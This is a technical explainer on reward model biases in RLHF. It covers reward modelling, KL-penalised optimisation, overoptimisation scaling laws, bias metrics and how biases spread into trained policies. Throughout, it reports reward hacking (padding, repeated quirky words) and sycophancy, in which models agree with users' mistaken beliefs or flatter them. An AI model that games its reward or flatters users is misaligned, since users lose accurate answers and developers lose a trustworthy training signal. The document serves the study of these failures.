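# Reward Model Biases in Language Model Training

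## What is a reward model, and how does training use its scores?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how much people would like the answer. It learns to do this from human raters, who compare answers and pick the better one, by predicting their picks. Developers use reward models to train the language models behind chatbots. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model bias is a consistent tendency to give higher scores to answers with a trait that people do not want, such as flattery or padding. A language model trained on biased scores can acquire that trait.

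RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) was an early application to text, and OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from the language model GPT-3. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Developers now combine RLHF with several other stages of training, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains. RLHF is still the usual tool when a good answer is easy to recognize but hard to specify, as with tone or style.

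### From a rater's choice to a score

If asked "How long should I boil an egg?", a model fresh from pretraining on web text might respond with more questions of the same kind, because it has only learned to continue documents. So developers first fine-tune it on example answers that people have written. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this step. The fine-tuned model answers the question, but differently each time. One answer might give seven minutes for a soft yolk and ten for a hard one, while another compliments the question and takes four paragraphs to give the same times. A rater who reads both might pick the short one.

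A single choice is weak evidence, so developers collect many. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and gathered rankings on about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters, but its last layer output a single number instead of predicting the next word.

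What connects that number to the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Say the short egg answer has a reward of 1.5 and the padded one has 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% probability that a rater prefers the short answer. A difference of 2 would give 88%, and a difference of 0 would give 50%.

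Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. With the egg rewards above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked the short answer and 1.31 if they picked the padded one, so training adjusts the parameters more when the model gave the rater's choice a low probability. The data record only which answer won each comparison, so the model has to infer the raters' reasons from patterns across thousands of pairs.

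The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 predict exactly the same choices as 1.5 and 0.5. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, a different constant can be added for each prompt without changing the predictions. A reward of 3 for an answer about eggs and 2 for an answer about taxes therefore does not mean that the first answer is better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) lists this freedom to add constants among the reasons why no amount of preference data fully determines a learned reward. Developers usually pick a zero point. For example, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the human-written example answers averaged zero.

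### Training against the score

The language model now goes back into training. In this setting it goes by the name of policy: for each prompt it defines a probability distribution over all possible answers. A frozen copy from before this stage serves as the reference policy. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

mean reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Developers estimate it by drawing many answers from the policy, dividing each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference policy, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero when the two policies are identical and large when the policy often produces text that the reference policy would almost never produce. Developers add the penalty because the reference policy already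 writes sensible text, and they do not want the policy to lose that ability as it is trained for higher reward.

The number β controls how heavily training penalizes a policy for moving away from the reference policy. Suppose that the reference policy gives the short egg answer 20% of the time and the padded one 80% of the time, for a mean reward of 0.7. A policy that always gave the short answer would get a reward of 1.5, at a KL divergence of log(1/0.2), or about 1.61. With β = 1, its reward minus the penalty is 1.5 − 1.61 = −0.11, which is worse than the 0.7 from staying at the reference policy, where the penalty is zero. With β = 0.1, the penalty shrinks to 0.16 and the total is 1.34, so always giving the short answer is better.

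The best policy generally lies somewhere between standing still and switching completely, and it has an exact formula:

π*(answer) = π_ref(answer) · exp(reward/β) / Z.

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by an exponential factor that depends on the reward. Dividing by Z, the sum of these products over all answers to the prompt, makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective equals −β times the KL divergence between the policy and π*, plus a term that does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest at π*.

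For the egg prompt, the formula gives the short answer a share of about 40% at β = 1, 65% at β = 0.5 and 99.98% at β = 0.1. A smaller β means stronger optimization. Papers differ on this notation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) writes the penalty weight as 1/β, so a larger β means stronger optimization. From here on, β is the penalty weight itself, as in Lambert.

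Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the policy, because the constant cancels when dividing by Z. It therefore doesn't matter here that the Bradley–Terry model leaves this constant undetermined. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, as Lamparth and colleagues note, so two reward models that rank all answers identically can still produce different policies. An answer that the reference policy would never write keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward. The formula favors high-scoring answers whether or not they deserve their scores. If the reward model had given the extra point to padded answers instead, their share would have risen from 80% to practically 100% at β = 0.1.

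### PPO, GRPO and best-of-N

The optimum can be computed by hand when there are only two possible answers. Real prompts have too many possible answers to list, so developers can't compute Z and have to approximate the optimum. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, the policy writes answers and a separate network predicts how much reward to expect. PPO then raises the probability of words that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of the others. A clipping rule limits how much the policy can change in one update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, doesn't need the separate network. Instead, the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

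Such runs may not reach the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues treat PPO as an approximation of it when the run nearly converges and the model is flexible enough. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO at β = 0.02. At that setting, the exact optimum would multiply the odds between two answers by exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹, for every point of difference in reward. Their 600-step run presumably stopped well short of that. The formula is a better guide to the direction of training than to where a given run ends up. According to Lambert, many recipes for training models to reason drop the KL penalty. Then only the length of the run and the algorithm's own limits on updates keep the policy near its starting point.

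Best-of-N uses the reward model without any further training. The reference policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. In the egg example, best-of-4 returns the short answer 59% of the time and best-of-16 returns it 97% of the time. Larger N means stronger optimization. As long as ties are rare, the distance from the reference policy, measured by KL divergence, is log N − (N − 1)/N. This distance grows slowly relative to the computation required, from about 6 for a thousand samples to about 10 for sixty thousand. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the winning answers, which Lambert calls rejection sampling.

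Some methods don't need a reward model of this kind. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, and some developers get their scores from a language model acting as a judge or from an automatic correctness check.

### Reward hacking

Training maximizes the reward, but the reward is only a stand-in for the good answers developers want. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy gains reward in ways that do not serve what the reward was supposed to measure. Lambert's examples include long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare words that a policy repeats because some quirk of the reward model scores them highly. He separates this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward earns higher scores on new prompts too, but the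 scores are a flawed measure of what developers want. Economists call this general pattern Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In InstructGPT, several steps separated the learned reward from what people wanted. The contractors who compared responses had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what users were after. They agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they had trained on 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time. This is about as well as one contractor predicts another, but it still leaves more than a quarter of choices wrongly predicted. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because that was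 what the researchers really cared about. The reward model therefore learned a different standard from the one used in the evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues describe the resulting model as following the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than human values in general.

Measuring the damage from over-optimizing such a proxy requires a known true reward, and with human raters that would take an enormous number of new judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized against these smaller models with PPO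 and with best-of-N. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

The curves were regular enough to predict. For best-of-N, the gold score follows d · (a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants estimated from the data. The score peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using experiments with up to a thousand samples, and it still fit at sixty thousand. Bigger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, so the penalty worked like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

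*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. It proves, in a simplified model where the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve, that the gain in true reward grows at most like √min(K, log M). K is the KL divergence from the reference policy that training allows, and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the reference policy does not raise this limit and risks over-optimization. More data raises the limit slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by about 41% if K is large enough. Real answers are not independent draws, since a reward model applies what it learns about one padded answer to others. The formula still fit well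 in experiments where a gold model with 70 billion parameters labeled up to 300,000 pairs to train much smaller reward models.

Both sets of experiments treat the gold model as the truth by definition, so the curves measure only the loss from copying it imperfectly. The gold model of Gao and colleagues was itself trained on human choices. If those humans tended to prefer padded answers, the gold model may well have learned the same preference, and a policy that learned to pad would then have appeared to improve.

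## What counts as a reward model bias?

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) defines reward model biases as "consistent and undesirable preferences". A preference is consistent if it holds on average over many prompts, so one odd score does not show a bias. The preference must also be undesirable, so even a strong preference for correct answers is not a bias, because developers want it. Checking for a bias therefore requires measuring both the reward model's preferences and those of whoever decides what is desirable.

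### Bias strength and the judge's win rate

An attribute is a trait that one can describe in words and judge present or absent in an answer, such as "opens by praising the question". Wang and colleagues test an attribute A on counterfactual pairs: two answers to the same prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, only in A. For the egg question, one version could be "Boil it for seven minutes" and the other "Great question! Boil it for seven minutes." The bias strength of a reward model R toward A is the average difference in reward:

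R(A) = E_x E_i [R(x, y_i with A) − R(x, y_i without A)].

Here x is a prompt from a chosen set, i indexes the pairs of answers to that prompt, and each E is an average. Because the two answers in a pair share a prompt, any constant the reward model adds for that prompt cancels out.

The judge's win rate is the same kind of average for a judge who only picks winners:

J(A) = E_x E_i J(x, y_i with A, y_i without A).

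The J inside the average equals 1 if the judge prefers the version with A, 0 if the judge prefers the version without it, and 0.5 for a tie. An indifferent judge has a win rate of 0.5. Wang and colleagues count A as a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5, meaning that A raises the reward on average but the judge prefers the version without A more often than the version with it.

A reward model can also penalize a good trait, such as admitting uncertainty. The definition covers this case if we treat the absence of the trait as the attribute, which flips the sign of R(A) and changes J(A) to 1 − J(A).

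### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, count pairs instead of averaging rewards. Their skew is the share of counterfactual pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the version with the attribute. Their miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of human raters disagree:

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |m_i − h_i|.

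N is the number of pairs. For pair i, m_i is 1 if the reward model scores the version with the attribute higher and 0 otherwise, and h_i is 1 if most of the human judges preferred that version and 0 otherwise. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per attribute.

Suppose someone tests a reward model for a bias toward responses that praise the question, using five pairs and a majority vote of raters to judge them.

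| Pair | Reward with praise minus reward without | Reward model favors | People favor | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2 | praise | no praise | yes |
| 2 | +0.4 | praise | praise | no |
| 3 | −0.3 | no praise | no praise | no |
| 4 | +0.9 | praise | no praise | yes |
| 5 | +0.3 | praise | no praise | yes |

The differences add up to 2.5, so the bias strength is 0.5. People favor praise in one of the five pairs, a win rate of 0.2. Praise therefore meets both conditions for a bias. The skew is 80% and the miscalibration is 60%. But five pairs are too few to rule out luck. A one-sided t-test gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the reward differences and about 0.10 for the win rate. Wang and colleagues accept a bias only if both results are statistically significant after correcting for the number of attributes they tried.

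Bias strength and skew can point in opposite directions. If praise raised the reward by 0.1 points in four pairs and lowered it by 2 points in the fifth, the skew would still be 80%, but the bias strength would be −0.32. Bias strength also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward in the table would double the bias strength to 1.0 and leave the skew unchanged, so bias strengths from two reward models are comparable only when the rewards are on a common scale.

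Bharadwaj and colleagues judge a reward model's skew against the human skew, the share of pairs in which people favor the version with the attribute, rather than against 50%. This catches a problem that the definition with J(A) < 0.5 misses. If people like numbered lists in 60% of pairs and the reward model favors them in 95%, the reward model plainly overvalues lists. The J(A) < 0.5 definition does not count this as a bias, because the win rate is above 0.5.

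A reward model can have the same overall skew as human raters and still disagree with them on individual pairs. If each favored praise in half of the pairs, but in opposite halves, the miscalibration would be 100%. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a milder mismatch with sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Their reward models favored sycophantic answers about as often as people did, but often in different pairs.

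Bharadwaj and colleagues give zero as the ideal miscalibration, but a reward model can't reach it when people disagree. If 60% of people prefer one version of each answer, a majority of three random raters will pick that version only about 65% of the time. So a reward model that always picked the more popular version would still have a miscalibration of about 35%.

### Why use counterfactual pairs?

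It would be simpler to take a pile of existing answers and compare the average reward of those with the attribute to the average reward of those without it. Wang and colleagues give this as an alternative definition in an appendix:

R(A) = E_x [E(R(x, y) | A present) − E(R(x, y) | A absent)],

where the answers y come from a language model's own output. When that model is the reference policy, the result is the reward gap. They call this definition natural but didn't use it, partly because some attributes are too rare to sample. Five of the 17 attributes on their final list appeared in essentially none of the answers they had collected.

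Correlated traits are the other problem. Suppose a reward model takes off one point for typos and praise has no effect on its score. If 10% of the answers with praise contain typos and 50% of the answers without praise do, the answers with praise will score 0.4 points higher on average. This gap could be mistaken for a bias toward praise, but it would be zero on counterfactual pairs, which differ only in praise. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with sentiment, where negative texts happen to be sloppier than positive ones.

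Researchers can't write thousands of perfect pairs by hand, so they ask a language model to rewrite answers, adding or removing the attribute and changing nothing else. The model usually makes other changes too. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrected typos almost every time, whatever they had asked it to change. Comparing an original with its rewrite then measures the combined effect of changing the attribute and correcting the typos.

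Their remedy, which gives the paper its name (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), is to rewrite twice. Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of answer y that has the attribute and Re(y, 0) for one that lacks it. For an original with the attribute, RATE computes

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)),

and for an original without it,

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

The original drops out of the comparison. Both texts have been through the rewriter, so both have had their typos fixed.

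Reber and colleagues tested this on an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these, beginning "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the spelling, and the reward rose to −5.6. Based on that single rewrite, the estimated effect of starting with a vowel is −2. The second rewrite restored the vowel and kept the correct spelling, and the reward stayed at −5.6, so RATE estimates an effect of zero. As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from single rewrites and from simple averages fell further below zero, while RATE's stayed close to zero.

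The proof that RATE works rests on two assumptions. First, the rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. If GPT-4o added exclamation marks when it added praise but not when it removed praise, their effect on the reward would not cancel. Second, the side effects must add to the reward independently of the attribute. This would fail if the reward model lowered the reward more for typos in flattering answers than in other answers. Reber and colleagues offer these as sufficient conditions and don't claim that real rewriters always meet them.

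On several leading reward models, simple averages gave much larger effects for length than did RATE, which rewrites each response twice. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mostly an artifact of the simpler method. But Bharadwaj and colleagues also rewrote responses twice, and still found that reward models favored the wordier version about 60% of the time.

Adding a trait to an answer and removing it can change the reward by different amounts. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a proposed explanation of a reward to pass two tests. Adding the trait to the lower-scoring of two answers must raise that answer's reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring one must lower that answer's reward. When GPT-4o proposed explanations for one reward model, 46% passed the first test, 44% passed the second, and 36% passed both.

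Wang and colleagues rewrote only once. To save money, they used the original answer as the version without the attribute, after checking that most of their attributes were rare in the originals. They told the rewriter to make minimal edits and leave existing mistakes alone. They also repeated the rewriting with models from three companies so that one model's quirks wouldn't be mistaken for a bias, though this doesn't protect against side effects that all three models share. Some of their published pairs also differ in more than the attribute. In one, the original answer is "I can't fulfill that request," while the version that "describes common mistakes" leading to discovery is 29 words long. The second version could get a higher reward because it is longer, or because it says anything at all about the user's question. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee they fully isolated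 each attribute, and that an attribute their method finds may be a special case of a broader bias.

### Who decides what is undesirable?

Wang and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the judge in their experiments instead of people, because human judgements are expensive. They expected the choice of judge to matter little, and afterwards removed by hand any attributes that did not seem undesirable to people. This is surely fine for some attributes on their final list, such as triple spaces between words, which hardly anyone wants. But plenty of people would welcome two others on the list: suggesting a mental health professional to a conspiracy believer if the topic is causing distress, and adding a short checklist for reporting the behavior when a user asks for help with something unethical.

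Whether a language model can replace human judges depends on the question. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a language model judged whether answers broke specific rules against undesirable behavior. The model agreed with people 86.7% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (88.9%). But Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models acting as judges favored sycophantic answers in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. With such a judge, J(A) would be around 0.8, and the definition would not count sycophancy as a bias, however strongly the reward model favored it.

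*AltRA-Test* (2026) provides a test to run before replacing human annotators with a language model. It draws small panels of human judgements, swaps one person's judgement for the model's, and checks whether agreement within the panel gets noticeably worse. About 100 items are often enough. Passing shows that the model fits in with the human panel, but not that its judgements are right. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models generally agree more with the majority vote of human annotators than with individual ones, and warns that a majority vote may override a defensible minority reading.

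Real people's preferences don't settle what counts as a bias, because people can like answers that are bad for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated its answers 9% higher in quality, but they were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared a chatbot with no special instructions to the same model told to put accuracy ahead of agreement. When a user kept pushing back on factual questions, the model was right 81.9% of the time with the accuracy instruction and 59.6% without it. Participants in separate studies found the more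 accurate version less respectful and less satisfying.

These participants rated whole conversations in which their own views were at stake. The raters in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues read answers to opinions that were not their own, which may be why they were evenly split on sycophancy. Sycophancy could count as desirable if users' own ratings set the standard. It looks undesirable only by a different standard, such as accuracy or what happens to the user afterwards. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the judges were and what they were asked to judge.

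Even experts can disagree about that standard. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues (2026) in which three psychiatrists rated the same answers with the same scoring guide. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Interviews showed that they disagreed because they used incompatible clinical frameworks, so averaging more ratings would not have produced a shared standard. Existing reward models also represent the opinions of some groups in the general public better than others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared the opinions implied by rewards with survey answers from different demographic groups, and found that all the reward models tested represented much the same groups well or poorly.

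### Traits that are partly informative

Unlike triple spacing, length is some evidence of an answer's quality, since a complete answer often needs more words than an incomplete one. A reward model that ignored length entirely might therefore miss something people value.

Lamparth and colleagues separate spurious features from structurally relevant ones, relative to a list of measurable features such as length, confidence and flattery. Among answers to the same prompt that differ in only one listed feature, that feature is spurious if true quality is the same on average however the feature varies. If average quality varies with it, the feature is structurally relevant.

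Whether a feature counts as relevant or spurious depends on which other features are on the list. For example, longer answers may be better only because they contain more useful facts. If useful facts aren't on the list, length stands in for them and is classified as relevant, but adding them to the list may make length spurious. Lamparth and colleagues expect their definition to classify length as relevant in general because it contributes directly to completeness, although it also reflects other things, such as hedging and sycophancy. A yes-or-no classification can't separate the useful part of length from the padding. They also point out that some features can't vary freely. A three-word answer, for instance, may have no realistic counterpart that differs only in having twenty exclamation marks.

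For such traits, it makes more sense to ask how much they raise the reward than whether they raise it at all. The human skew can serve as a benchmark if people and the reward model rate the same pairs. The wording of the rewriting instruction also matters, because "make this longer" and "repeat the same points in more words" test different attributes. Bharadwaj and colleagues meant to test wordiness, but their sample rewrite of a sentence on the benefits of exercise also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol, so a rater might have preferred it for that information.

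### A bias belongs to a set of prompts

The average in R(A) is taken over a chosen set of prompts, so the result can depend on the set. Wang and colleagues tested a leading reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, for a preference for lists. They found none on 512 prompts from a broad mixture, but a strong one on 64 prompts asking how to do everyday tasks. The preference may not be undesirable for those prompts, since numbered steps suit a recipe.

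An average over many prompts can hide a serious bias. If an attribute raises the score by one point on a tenth of prompts and lowers it by 0.2 points on the rest, its overall bias strength is −0.08, and it appears harmless. This is why Wang and colleagues searched for biases one topic at a time. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, also assume that the traits driving a reward model's scores vary between datasets, and rank them separately for each one.

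Lamparth and colleagues call the fixed set of prompts and answers used to test a reward model the audit distribution. Under their definition, whether a feature is spurious also depends on the audit distribution. For example, length could be spurious on one-line factual questions, where extra words add nothing, but relevant when the prompt requests a detailed explanation.

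## How does a bias in the reward change the trained model?

If a reward model scores praise too highly, a policy trained on it will probably praise users more often. The formula for the best policy shows how much more often. Shapira and colleagues used it to explain why sycophancy often grows during RLHF, but their derivation applies to any attribute.

### From rewards to frequencies

Take a single prompt, and let g equal 1 for answers with the attribute and 0 for all others. The average of g over the reference policy's answers is then the attribute's starting frequency, p. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability by a weight w = exp(reward/β) and divides by Z, the average weight. The attribute's new frequency is therefore E[g · w] / Z, and the change is

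E[g · w] / Z − E[g] = (E[g · w] − E[g] · E[w]) / Z = Cov(g, w) / Z.

Each E is an average over the reference policy's answers. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the attribute have higher weights on average than answers without it, and negative if they have lower weights. The right-hand side depends only on the reference policy, the reward model and β, so developers could in principle estimate the change before training.

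For a trait that is either present or absent, there is a more convenient form. Let m₁ be the average weight of the answers with the attribute and m₀ the average weight of those without it. Then

change in frequency = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

and the odds of the attribute, p/(1 − p), grow by a factor of m₁/m₀.

Suppose the reference policy praises the question in 5% of its answers, which means odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that the rewards of these answers have the same distribution as those of the other answers, but shifted up by one point. The shift multiplies the weights of the answers with praise by exp(1/β), so the odds of praise grow by the same factor, whatever the shape of the distribution. At β = 1, the odds grow 2.7-fold and praise appears in 12.5% of answers. At β = 0.2, they grow 148-fold and praise appears in 89% of answers. The table gives the new frequency for this and other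 starting points.

| Starting frequency | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 28% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.73% | 13% | 96% |
| one in a million | 0.0003% | 0.0007% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

The effect of a bias depends on its size relative to β. With β = 0.02, the setting Lamparth and colleagues used for their GRPO run, a bonus of 0.1 points for praise would raise its frequency from 5% to 89% at the exact optimum. A bias much smaller than the usual spread of rewards can therefore still largely determine how often a trait appears, provided that training runs long enough to get near the optimum.

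### Weak and strong optimization

When β is large compared with the differences in reward, exp(reward/β) is close to 1 + reward/β. The change in frequency is then approximately

p(1 − p) · (reward gap) / β,

with the gap measured on the reference policy's own answers. In the praise example it is 1. At β = 5 the approximation predicts a new frequency of 5.95%, and the exact value is 6.04%. At β = 1 it predicts 9.75% instead of the true 12.5%, so by then it gives the right direction but underestimates the size.

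Shapira and colleagues prove that if the covariance between attribute and reward is positive on average across prompts, the attribute becomes more common whenever optimization is weak enough, meaning for every β above some threshold. The theorem doesn't give the threshold's value. Below it, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh the average, because the exponential weights increasingly favor the highest-reward answers as β shrinks.

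An example adapted from theirs shows how the direction can reverse. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers agree with a user's mistaken belief, and each has a reward of 1. Of the answers that correct the user, 99% have a reward of 0, and 1% are excellent and have a reward of 3. The average reward is therefore 0.97 higher for agreeing than for correcting. At β = 1, agreement rises from 50% to 70%, as the higher average would suggest. At β = 0.5 it is only 60%, and at β = 0.2 it is below 1%.

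The direction of any further change depends on the reward gap among the current policy's answers, which may differ from the gap at the start. At β = 0.5, about 80% of the corrections that the policy still gives are excellent. Corrections now have a mean reward of 2.4 while agreement still has a reward of 1, so stronger optimization favors corrections. Conversely, a few flattering answers with extreme scores could make flattery spread even if honest answers score higher on average.

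### Traits that spread without earning a reward

The formula uses the reward gap rather than the bias strength because training selects among the policy's own answers, with all their correlated traits. A trait can therefore spread during training even if it has no effect of its own on the reward model's score.

In the earlier example, the reward model deducts a point for typos and ignores praise, and typos appear in 10% of the answers with praise and 50% of the others. Its bias strength toward praise is zero, but the reward gap is 0.4. If the reference policy praises the question 20% of the time, the best policy does so about 26% of the time at β = 1. However strong the optimization, praise never exceeds 31%, its share among the reference policy's answers without typos, because praise no longer predicts the reward once the typos are gone. A direct bonus for praise has no such ceiling, so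 whether the reward model favors a trait directly or only through a correlated one still matters for predicting how common the trait will become.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this kind of spread hitchhiking. They derive a covariance rule for a single training step, which turns out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If ω is an answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before, and s measures the trait, then

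change in the average of s = Cov(ω, s),

as long as an answer's trait score doesn't depend on the policy that wrote it. The result of Shapira and colleagues is the special case in which one big step leads from the reference policy to the optimum, so that ω = w/Z.

Soubki and colleagues tested the rule on sycophancy. They used a method similar to GRPO to train a language model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each question included a hint that another person had suggested one of the options. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In different runs the hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a control run had no hints. To measure sycophancy, they asked the model 512 questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time, and checked whether its answer changed with the hint.

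When the training hints had been right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint. When they had been right 10% or 25% of the time, or when training had no hints, the hint had almost no influence by the end. This fits the reward gap, because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, and following hints beats guessing only if they are right more often than that. Unlike praise in the typo example, following the hint was a way of getting correct answers in training, which may be why the model learned to do it so consistently.

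The summed covariances matched the measured change in sycophancy to within 0.033 on average. Because the Price equation is true by definition for traits of this kind, the match mainly confirms that a few samples per question are enough to estimate the covariance. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as bookkeeping rather than a forecast, since computing ω requires the policy from after the step.

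In a second experiment, which comes closer to forecasting, Soubki and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on school math problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively became less active. Most of the change happened in the first three to five of the 20 training steps, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that. The starting correlation therefore indicated the direction of the change but not its size.

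Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### Best-of-N

Choosing the highest-scoring of N answers has a similar effect. Let U be the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. That answer wins if the other N − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability U^(N−1). Any of the N samples could be the winner, so best-of-N multiplies the answer's probability by N · U^(N−1). Shapira and colleagues show that the change in an attribute's frequency is

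N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

With N = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes almost 14 times as likely, while an answer with the median score becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The result is exact as long as ties are negligible. It doesn't depend on a training run getting near its optimum, so best-of-N is a convenient way to test the theory.

Only the ranking of the answers matters here, so doubling every reward changes nothing, unlike in training.

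Best-of-N can return an answer with the attribute only if at least one of the N samples has it. If 5% of the original model's answers have the attribute, best-of-N can raise that frequency to at most 1 − 0.95^N, which is 56% for N = 16 and 96% for N = 64. It reaches this limit if every answer with the attribute scores higher than every answer without it.

A one-point bonus usually leaves the frequency of praise well below the limit, because many answers without praise still have high enough rewards to be selected. If the rewards of answers without praise follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and those of answers with praise follow the same curve shifted up one point, praise rises from 5% to about 19% with N = 16 and about 29% with N = 64. If the rewards varied less, the same bonus would more often determine which answer is selected.

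### Does the reward gap predict sycophancy?

To apply the theory to sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues needed to know how often reward models score agreement with a mistaken user above correction. They used factual questions from SycophancyEval, a public test set. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer. One user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think so but aren't sure. In other prompts, the user objects to the model's first answer and asks if it is sure.

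A language model wrote 128 answers to each prompt, 64 under instructions to support the user's view and never correct it, and 64 under instructions to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models, with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, then scored all the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher mean reward. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones did not favor agreeing answers less often.

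These numbers are a rough guide to the reward gap that matters in training. The answers came from a model following instructions, and a policy that agrees without being told to might write different ones. The agreeing answers may also have been warmer or more assertive. Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or sentiment, and they acknowledge that the reward models could have been responding to style. Some prompts don't contain a mistake, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue. The reward models are also small and fairly old, since the researchers wanted public ones that took little compute to run on many answers.

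If the reward favors agreement on 30–40% of prompts, it favors correction on most of the others. Whether training makes a policy more sycophantic overall depends on the average change across prompts. A few prompts where the reward gap is large and the reference policy is undecided can outweigh many where the gap is small or the reference policy almost always gives the same answer.

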